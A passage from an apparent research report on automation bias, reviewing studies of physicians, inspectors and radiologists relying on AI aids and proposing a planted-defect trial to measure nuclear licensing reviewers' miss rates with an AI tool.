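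*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes an unaided baseline. The team built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and returns an answer with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they committed to their own answer before seeing CORA's answer and sources. They then judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

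The physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's answers. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The citations strongly affected which advice physicians took. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. No source could really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug was enough to make the answer look well founded, even without the specific evidence.

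The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the quality of the citations at random. The physicians always answered unaided first, so some of the improvement may come from considering the question a second time. Still, the finding matters for tools like SimplifAI, because a genuine NRC document could lend false support to an answer such as the outdated temperature limit in the pump-room example.

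Most of these trials use short written cases with a fixed set of facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, however, the suggestions arrived while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. That study also reports a sign of over-reliance.

### How an average gain hides a loss

The average improved in both Skitka's first experiment and Chanda's, but the results look different when the cases are divided by whether the aid was right. Skitka's totals can be divided this way directly. For CORA, the split can be calculated from the published counts. The physicians began with 215 wrong answers. CORA had the right answer in 171 of these cases, and all 110 corrections came from that group. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, made up of the other 44 and the 48 in which only the physician was right.

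| Experiment | Cases | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Monitor right (88 events) | 82% | 94% |
| Skitka | Monitor silent (6) | 97% | 59% |
| Skitka | Monitor's instruction wrong (6) | about 100% | 35% |
| Skitka | All 100 events | 84% | 89% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard model, no heatmap | 73% | 76% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased model, no heatmap | 73% | 62% |
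| Chanda and colleagues | CORA right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA wrong (92) | 52% | 34% |
| Chanda and colleagues | All 736 decisions | 71% | 83% |

If a wrong final answer counts as a miss and a correct answer from CORA counts as a flag, the last three rows give all the reviewer probabilities. On questions CORA got wrong, the physicians' probability of a miss was 0.48 before they saw its answer (h) and 0.66 after (h0). On questions it got right, the probability fell from 0.27 (h) to 0.10 (h1). The questions CORA got wrong were therefore also harder for the physicians on their own, and seeing its answer made the physicians do worse on them.

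Whether the average goes up or down depends on how often the aid is wrong. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the aid is right and L the loss when it is wrong. The two cancel out when the aid is wrong in this share of cases:

break-even share = G / (G + L)

For Skitka's students, G was 12.7 percentage points and L, averaged over silent and wrong events, was 51.6. The break-even share was therefore about 20 percent, above the 12 percent of events in which the monitor failed. The same calculation gives about 20 percent for Jabbour's models without heatmaps, if the biased model is counted as the failing aid. For CORA it gives about 47 percent, because L was only 18.5 points and G was almost as large. These limits are rough, since people would presumably stop following a tool that was wrong half the time.

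The average can even rise while people check less. As a tool improves, L may grow, but it applies to fewer cases.

### Less searching, anchoring and learned trust

People who follow wrong advice may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have given it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by putting the evidence in plain view. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft and hearing a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

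Students who judged a conflict between a computer and gauges mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), they averaged 0.01. Another 69 students, who judged a similar conflict in a car, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had gone wrong mainly because they did not check the gauges before acting.

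That explanation fits a busy simulator well and probably fits document review too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that automation bias grows as outputs become harder to verify independently. An operator can read a gauge in a second, but a reviewer confirming that an uprate leaves a room's ventilation unaffected may have to open several chapters and an old calculation.

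Failure to look at the evidence can't explain all of these errors. Jabbour's clinicians had the X-ray in front of them, and some had a heatmap that pointed to the wrong body part. Chanda's physicians had worked out the right answer before giving it up. People in both trials had the information but gave it too little weight. Skitka's students were also told each source's reliability as a percentage, which no reviewer gets.

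A second mechanism is anchoring, in which an initial answer sways later judgement, whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the label. If that holds for regulators, a colleague's wrong summary could do similar harm, and a fair baseline without AI has to include the briefings and precedents that reviewers already get from each other.

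Time pressure may increase people's reliance on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which about 7 percent of cases showed automation bias in its purest form, meaning errors that would have been unlikely without the AI's input. A time limit did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect a change. It did seem to make them worse, because participants' judgements moved closer to the AI's wrong output. The size of the effect may be quite different for a reviewer working to a fixed licensing deadline, who has weeks rather than the short exercise these participants had.

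Past accuracy builds trust, but people can over-rely on a tool without overestimating its accuracy, contrary to the usual explanation. Students in Skitka's experiment thought the monitor announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, yet they still relied on it too heavily. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer (−0.44). The students answered these questions after the trials, however, so noticing the monitor's mistakes could have caused both their low opinion of it and their better performance.

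People in the CORA study had good reason to trust the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, CORA was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. Treating a supportive citation as a sign of a correct answer therefore usually works. It fails when the citation seems supportive but the answer is wrong, and in those cases the reviewer's own judgement is the only remaining check.

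### Ignored advice and pairs that trail the AI

Chanda and colleagues also give the clearest count of under-reliance. In 61 of the 171 decisions where the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA was right, the physician did not adopt the correct answer. That is more than three times the 17 right answers that physicians abandoned when CORA was wrong. (The other six harmful changes, oddly, happened where CORA had agreed with the physician's first answer.) A campaign to make these physicians more sceptical could easily have lost more correct answers than it saved.

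The balance between over-reliance and rejection of correct advice varies between tools and tasks. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports over-reliance on an AI agent at 23.9 percent and rejection of correct output at 4.6 percent, but the physicians only said which outputs they would rely on and did not have to act on them. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) reports numerical evidence of automation bias among physicians choosing treatments, although their comments suggest an aversion to algorithms.

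One trial in working clinics found no sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They took this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the AI's text, but the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

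Because people both accept bad advice and reject good advice, a person with an AI often does worse than the AI alone. Across the 736 decisions, CORA answered about 87.5 percent of the questions correctly, while the physicians who could see its answers reached 82.6 percent. Either the physician or CORA was initially right in 94 percent of the decisions, so physicians who always chose correctly between their own answer and CORA's would have scored 94 percent. Skitka's aided students did about as well as the monitor alone, with 89 correct responses per 100 events against its 88.

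Larger trials give a similar result. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians with GPT-4 in Goh's treatment study did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither was automatically better than the AI alone. Wang and colleagues pooled studies of clinicians with language models and found that assisted clinicians did better on average than unassisted ones on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the risks of bias and selective publication were substantial.

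Besides a pooled comparison with unassisted people, a regulator needs the harder comparison with the AI alone, which shows whether the human reviewer adds anything. In 31 decisions, a physician kept a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one, and all 31 would have been errors without the physician. Human checks exist for such decisions, which counts against reading these results as a case for removing the reviewer. A tool's score on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to how many such decisions there would be in a reactor application.

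### Whether expertise protects

The evidence suggests that experts resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but not as reliably as agencies assume when they promise expert validation. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent of images correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

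*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do. It cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they had been without AI advice. The false fire warning also misled the airline pilots despite their professional status, and general training in AI did not prevent the drop among Qazi and colleagues' physicians.

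Expertise can fail in this way because experts can apply it only to what they examine. If a specialist skips a chapter because of a tool's summary, their experience can't help them find a deficiency in it. Expertise should protect best against errors visible in the output, such as an implausible temperature, and least against omissions that leave the output looking normal.

When the suggestion was right in the mammography study, the least experienced readers scored 79.7 percent, the middle group 81.3 percent and the most experienced 82.3 percent. This points to another risk for an agency that is losing senior staff, because a manager who judged reviewers by their work on applications the tool had handled correctly would see little difference between a new recruit and a veteran.

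## Reliance on AI in inspection and in long licensing reviews

Inspectors' work resembles the experiments on automated advice fairly closely. An inspector looks at an image, a gauge or a weld, decides within minutes whether something is wrong, and goes on to the next one, whereas a licensing reviewer spends months on text. The findings should therefore carry over more easily to inspection than to licensing. Researchers have tested them on trainee weld inspectors and on radiologists, who do a very similar job.

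### Rare faults

Inspection is largely visual search, or looking for a target among many things that resemble it. In non-destructive testing (NDT), for example, inspectors use ultrasound, X-rays or electric currents to find flaws in a component without damaging it. They have to distinguish the few signals caused by cracks from the many caused by the component's shape. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues, in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, describe the work as technically demanding but very tedious, because most of what inspectors examine has no flaws.

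People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable. Suppose a flawed weld is four times as likely as a sound one to produce a certain faint mark. If half of all welds are flawed, a weld with the mark has a 4 in 5 chance of being flawed. If only 1 in 100 is flawed, the chance drops to about 1 in 26. An inspector who dismisses the mark will then be right nearly always, but will fail to report the few flawed welds that have it.

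An automated aid makes faults even rarer among the items it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 welds are flawed, and the aid flags 16 of the flawed welds and 50 sound ones. About 1 in 4 flagged welds is flawed, but only 4 of the 934 unflagged welds are, or about 1 in 234, compared with 1 in 50 before the aid was introduced. An inspector who looks less carefully at unflagged welds is therefore responding to a real drop in the chance of finding a flaw, but h0 still rises. This is an inference from the rare-target effect, but it suggests that telling inspectors to trust the software less would not fully solve the problem.

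### A weld report with seven errors

The most direct test in NDT comes from *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a dissertation on inspecting the welds of canisters for spent nuclear fuel. Specialists had rated eddy current testing, which uses electric currents to find flaws in metal, less risky than the other inspection methods they assessed. They believed it was reliable, and software was already available to evaluate its data. Bertović wanted to know what would happen if people trusted such software and it failed.

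Bertović prepared a report with seven errors and presented it to 70 trainees as the software's output. It covered seven images of a weld containing 36 flaw signals, and the trainees had to confirm that it listed every signal and gave its size correctly. The errors were three missing signals, two wrong sizes and two false findings. After excluding two people who had apparently misunderstood the task, Bertović found that the trainees had accepted about half of the errors and that everyone had accepted at least one.

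On average, the trainees missed 1.75 of the three signals missing from the report, so h0 was about 0.58. They almost never missed a signal that the report had listed correctly, so h1 was about 0.01. The experiment had no group without the report, so it gives no value for h and can't show that the report made people miss more.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees show how some of these errors happened. Only 39 percent measured all the signals, as the written procedure required, and those who checked less overlooked more of the missing signals. Half the trainees had read that the software's results were "almost always correct" and half that they were "not always correct", but both groups rated its performance about equally after using it.

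About 71 percent of the trainees also introduced errors by changing at least one size that the report had right. Their final reports contained 94 percent of the signals, up from 91 percent in the software's version, but the share with correct sizes fell from 94 to 86 percent. Wrong sizes matter because inspectors use the size of a flaw to judge how serious it is. Bertović suspects that many trainees had misunderstood the sizing task, and experienced inspectors might not make the same mistake.

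Trainees who were less inclined to take risks followed more of the report's wrong entries, on average 2.4 out of four compared with 1.7 for the others. An agency that hires cautious people may therefore get staff who find it safer to agree with the software. Trainees who discovered an error early accepted fewer errors overall, 2.9 out of seven compared with 4.1 for the others. An early discovery was likely because the report was wrong on 18 percent of its items. A good commercial tool would make fewer errors, so its users would rarely find one early.

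There is little other evidence from industrial inspection. Airport baggage screening would be a natural comparison, because software marks suspected explosives on X-ray images, but Chavaillaz and colleagues could identify only a few studies of such aids. *Risk-based Performance Assessment from Fully Manual to Human-Robot Teaming* (Yang, Demichela and colleagues, 2024) compares manual inspection of pressurised tanks with inspection by a person and a robot. Its human error probabilities, such as 0.07 for failing to make an observation, are published values adjusted using expert opinion, so the comparison can't show whether inspectors look less carefully when a robot helps.

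### Mammograms in the laboratory and in the clinic

Breast screening offers much better evidence. Radiologists search X-rays for something rare, software marks suspicious areas, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers the radiologists missed.

In a 2004 experiment summarised by Bertović, Alberdi and colleagues gave experienced readers 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The software marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed nine. Readers who used the software found significantly fewer of the 20 cancers it had mismarked or missed than readers who worked without it.

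*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a newer eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. In this report's terms, their miss rate was h = 0.29 without AI and h0 = 0.61 with it. Dratsch's radiologists were similarly prone to commission errors, performing very badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

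The Swedish MASAI trial looks very different. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its final results in January. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, 19 of whom they later excluded, to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk and gave the radiologists decision support. One radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

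| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row follows from the first two, since 6.4 is about 80.5 percent of 6.4 + 1.55. The whole process therefore missed 19.5 percent of cancers with AI and 26.2 percent without it, and the radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. The number of cancers found between screenings fell from about 93 to about 82. That drop could easily be due to chance, but the result is enough to show that the AI process was no worse on that measure. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

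These results do not contradict the reader experiments, which deliberately included many more AI errors than a radiologist would meet at work. In Dratsch's experiment the suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. The Swedish trial measured the total, with AI errors at their natural rate. Suppose the AI failed to mark 20 of every 100 cancers and readers then missed 61 percent of those, as in the eye-tracking study. Suppose they also missed 9 percent of the 80 it did mark:

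0.20 × 0.61 + 0.80 × 0.09 = 0.194

That is almost exactly the trial's 19.5 percent, although the 20 and 9 percent are invented. A programme could therefore find more cancers overall while its readers became twice as likely to miss the ones the AI had missed. The published totals would also fit readers who were unaffected when the AI flagged nothing. To tell which happened, researchers would need separate detection rates for the cancers the AI flagged and those it didn't.

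AI can also help in other arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a Korean programme with a single reader detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, the radiologists first read the images without seeing the AI's result, so h0 and h were the same at that stage. An examination with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

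A regulator could reasonably take the Swedish result as evidence that a good tool in a well-defined search can reduce total misses even when it saves work. But at least one radiologist looked at every examination, however low its score, while an area of an uprate application that goes into Bin 1 may get no specialist review. Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses within two years, when women develop symptoms, whereas a regulator may wait decades to learn about its own.

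### Stein's argument about slow reviews

We found no published trial of nuclear licensing reviewers using AI. The NRC's human factors experts study people who work with AI, but their 2026 conference session, *Me, Myself, and AI*, covered remote and autonomous operations, not the agency's own reviews. Analysts therefore have to reason about licensing from evidence in other settings.

Stein notes that most research on automation bias concerns decisions made in seconds or minutes. A slow review removes some causes of error found in quick decisions and adds others. Reviewers have time to think, they must write down their reasons, and several layers of staff look at the result. But they can get used to a reliable tool and leave it to read documents that nobody can easily take in whole. They may also lose skills they no longer practise, or assume that a colleague has checked. Stein thinks the danger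 comes from a tool that is good enough to trust, because an agency would soon abandon a plainly unreliable one.

The support for these points is uneven.

| Part of the argument | What Stein relies on | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| More time protects | Experiments on risky choices made quickly or slowly | Data, but from a different task |
| Written reasons protect | General reasoning | Inference |
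| Several layers protect | A description of how regulators organise reviews | Inference |
| Reviewers get used to the tool | Reviews of earlier automation research | Data from other work; inference for licensing |
| Reviewers hand over dense reading | The same research, and the size of applications | Mostly inference |
| Skills fade | A review of research on complacency | Inference for licensing |
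| Responsibility spreads out | Experiments with crews and individuals | Data, mainly from students |

The experiments on time pressure give only modest support for the idea that longer reviews protect against reliance on AI. In one set, time pressure had little effect on choices that involved only gains, but it changed choices that involved possible losses. No participant in any of the experiments had to find a contradiction in a long document. Stein therefore says the protection comes from independent reasoning, which time alone does not guarantee. A reviewer could spend a six-month review working only from the tool's summary.

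Written reasons are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Stein warns that a record which merely repeats the AI's reasoning would look like a review without functioning as one. In a study of simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who writes a justification after accepting the tool's answer could make the same honest mistake and record supporting evidence that the application does not contain. If so, an auditor who read only the safety evaluation would not notice the error.

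In the same experiment, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may exist because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. The experiment gives an agency little reason to expect that adding a signature line would do much to reduce reviewers' errors.

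People may also get used to automation over a career. Bertović cites an earlier study of professional pilots in which the more experienced ones were less likely to notice events that the automation had failed to signal. This fits Stein's account of habituation and goes against the usual assumption that veterans are the safest check. However, the study compared different pilots at one time, and nobody has followed the same reviewers through years of using a tool.

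### Whether skills fade

The best direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for polyps that could turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Because many clinics use the software for only some procedures, researchers can measure how well the same doctors do without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Since the researchers did not assign procedures at random,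 a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain part of the fall.

A larger Norwegian study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

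| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years, although the doctors may have been improving with practice.

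The Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss, because the statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software.

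If that is right, the Polish result is the more relevant one for a regulator, whose staff would use AI on some tasks and work without it on others in the same week. Their unaided work could get worse because they had got out of the habit of searching, even without any permanent loss of knowledge. This decline would also distort a comparison between AI-assisted and unaided reviews. If the unaided reviewers used the tool on other applications, their h might already be higher than before the tool arrived, which would make the tool look better than it is.

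Neither study answers the longer-term question that worries Stein. Spotting a polyp takes attention and trained perception, and the researchers looked for changes over months or a few years. A licensing reviewer has to know which assumptions in a cooling calculation tend to go wrong, and that may take many years to learn. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so their results are weak evidence about recruits who never do the work unaided.

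### Whether another reviewer helps

Agencies most readily mention several layers of review as a protection. Stein agrees that they are one, but warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked the AI, and cites evidence that teams did no better than individuals at noticing what automation had missed.

Stein refers to a paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on accountability, but the crew experiment appears in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) and, in more detail, in the earlier report to NASA. In this simulator study, 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. Overall, participants missed about 31 percent of the events that the monitor failed to announce. Two people who each missed 31 percent independently would together miss only about 10 percent, so adding a second person should have made a visible difference.

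One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Those watching in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those watching alone. The simulator task may also have limited what the co-pilot could add, since the co-pilot had arithmetic to do and only the pilot could press the buttons.

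The experiment also varied what students were told. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 of the monitor's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen helped significantly. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

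The evidence that crews do no better than individuals comes from these students. NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. But that experiment had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

Layers of licensing review also work differently from a crew. The students watched the same screen at the same time and had seconds to react, whereas a branch chief reads a draft after the specialist has finished it and can take a day over a doubtful page. Two further experiments by Bertović are closer to licensing review, because one person evaluated weld images and another checked the results afterwards.

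In one study, people who expected a second inspector to repeat their work did as well as when they worked alone. In the other, checkers received the results of an earlier inspector, and some heard that this person had years of experience. Bertović expected them to be less careful, but they were not. As a group, they found more of the flaws and reported fewer false ones than the earlier inspector.

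That is encouraging for sequential review, but a flaw in the design weakens the evidence considerably. The earlier inspector's results contained 13 errors instead of the planned nine, and the checkers could see that the work was poor. Bertović thinks they may have made an extra effort to compensate. A reviewer who receives a polished AI summary, or a colleague's draft based on one, has no such reason to be suspicious. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66 percent of working inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find something another inspector had missed.

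Later reviewers, like individual experts, should catch visible errors more easily than omissions. A branch chief who knows the plant may question an outdated temperature limit in the draft evaluation. But if neither the AI nor the specialist noticed the problem in the pump room, the branch chief could find it only by searching the application again.

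## Measuring reviewers' error rates with planted defects

A regulator can measure how often its reviewers miss deficiencies by planting some in the applications they review. If it randomly assigns which reviews use the AI tool, any difference in results beyond random variation is the effect of the tool. The trial has to measure h0 and h1 separately, because the number of deficiencies an assisted review misses depends on both.

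### The assisted miss rate

A deficiency gets past an assisted review if the tool and the reviewer both miss it (a × h0), or if the tool flags it and the reviewer fails to act on the flag ((1 − a) × h1). Adding the two gives:

assisted miss rate = a·h0 + (1 − a)·h1

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this formula in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* to radiologists whose software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The formula requires no assumptions about how the tool influences people, because h0 and h1 include any such influence.

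Suppose that unaided reviewers miss 20 percent of deficiencies (h = 0.20) and that assisted reviewers miss 5 percent of those the tool flags (h1 = 0.05). The table compares two invented tools.

| | Stronger tool | Weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misses (a) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reviewer misses what the tool missed (h0) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Missed by both (a·h0) | 0.050 | 0.180 |
| Flagged, but missed by the reviewer ((1 − a)·h1) | 0.045 | 0.035 |
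| Assisted miss rate | 0.095 | 0.215 |

The stronger tool cuts misses by more than half, even though its users overlook half of what it fails to flag. The weaker tool makes the review slightly worse than no tool at all. The value of h0 at which a tool stops helping is:

break-even h0 = (h − (1 − a)·h1) / a

For the weaker tool this is (0.20 − 0.035) / 0.30 = 0.55. For the stronger tool it is 1.55. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no amount of over-reliance could make review with that tool worse than unaided review.

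Strigini and colleagues point out that improving the tool cannot bring the miss rate below h1 unless the reviewers change too. They also warn that reviewers may become less attentive as a tool gets better. Suppose the developer halves the stronger tool's misses, to a = 0.05, and reviewers respond by checking only what it flags, so h0 rises to 1. The assisted miss rate would then be 0.0975, slightly higher than before the improvement.

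### Building the review packages

For power uprates, the trial team could cut past applications into packages of about 20 sections, each small enough for a specialist to review in a few days. The team would then plant defects in some sections, for instance by changing an electrical load in one chapter so that it contradicts another, and leave most unchanged. If every section had a defect, a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

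The planted defects should resemble real ones. Good sources would be the NRC's past questions to applicants and faults that were discovered only after a plant had started up. Some of the defects should be subtle. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with inserted errors. The strongest systems caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors, and almost every system did better as the errors became more blatant.

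The team runs the AI tool on every package and saves the output, so that all assisted reviewers see the same output. It has to contain correct flags and false findings in clean sections, and it has to miss some defects. If the tool misses too few defects, the team can delete some of its correct flags. The team can then randomly choose which reviewers see the flag for a given defect, which allows a clean comparison between reviewers who saw it and those who didn't. But people may also find these defects easier to catch than the ones the tool really misses, so the team should report results for deleted flags and real misses separately.

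Some of the planted defects should be omissions, such as a missing analysis. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal documents, notes that a reviewer can find what an AI has left out only by redoing the work. AI tools have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions.

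Omissions are hard to plant because long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A licence application is far longer, and an editor could easily overlook a second mention in another chapter.

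Using old applications creates another problem, because SimplifAI's sources may include the original application and the agency's evaluation of it. The tool could then catch a planted defect by finding the correct figure in the original, which it could not do with a new application. The team would have to remove those documents from the tool's sources before the test.

### Assigning reviewers and scoring their findings

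Each reviewer should work on several packages, some with the tool and some without, and never see the same package twice. Differences in skill then affect both conditions equally. The order of the two conditions should be random, in case people who start with the tool carry a habit of skimming into their unaided reviews. Both conditions need the same deadline and access to precedents.

Unaided reviewers need an explicit rule against using AI. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers looked for inserted errors in a paper written by AI agents. The unaided group could use keyword search but not chatbots, coding agents or AI-enabled editors. NRC staff already have AI tools at work, so those doing unaided reviews would need a similar instruction.

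Scoring needs judgement because reviewers write their findings in their own words. Someone who writes "check the ventilation calculation" may or may not have noticed that two chapters contradict each other. The team should therefore decide before the trial what counts as finding each defect. *DiscoveryAgent*'s reviewers had to give a summary, a location and an explanation for every finding, which makes matching easier. Two people should score each review without knowing whether the reviewer had the tool. A standard form helps conceal this, since text pasted from a chatbot would reveal it.

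FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, is the closest thing to an official standard for such trials. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the guidance calls for readings with and without the software and a rigorous procedure for establishing the right answers. It also encourages researchers to set their hypotheses and statistical methods in advance.

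### Harder defects or less searching

A high h0 does not prove automation bias, because the defects that a tool misses may also be harder for people to find. Strigini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, h0 can exceed h1 even if the tool does not influence reviewers. To detect reliance, an analyst has to compare h0 with the miss rate of unaided reviewers on the same defects.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 readers examine 60 mammograms with the help of detection software. The readers missed 79 percent of the nine cancers the software had not marked. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were almost invisible, so they showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software.

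Those unaided readers missed 32 percent of all 30 cancers and 54 percent of the nine unmarked ones. The difficulty of the unmarked cases therefore accounts for about 22 of the 47 percentage points between the unaided miss rate for all 30 cancers and the miss rate with the software. The other 25 points may be an effect of the software.

Even the 25-point estimate may be too high. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first one's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The aided readers also found fewer of the cancers the software had marked correctly, 81 percent compared with 90 percent for the unaided readers. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean the groups differed in skill or caution.

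The invented stronger tool shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 38 percent of the deficiencies the tool would miss and 18 percent of those it would flag, which averages to the original 20 percent. Reliance on the tool then raises the miss rate for the deficiencies it misses from 38 percent, not 20 percent, to 50 percent. Per 1,000 deficiencies, this adds 12 misses, while the correct flags prevent 117. The net reduction of 105 lowers the overall miss rate from 20 percent to 9.5 percent.

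Omissions may be the best defects for detecting reviewers' reliance on an AI tool. AI checkers in Fox's study did little better than guessing at spotting them, but physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors. If the same is true of licensing reviewers, those working alone should find many of the omissions that the tool misses, and any reliance on the tool would be easy to detect.

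The analyst should also look at reviewers individually. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that a mammography aid helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones, although it had no effect on average.

### More findings or better detection

Reviewers with an AI tool may find more deficiencies simply because they report more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates two things that affect the number of findings. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a defective section from a clean one. The decision threshold, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies both to people checking AI-assisted work:

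d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

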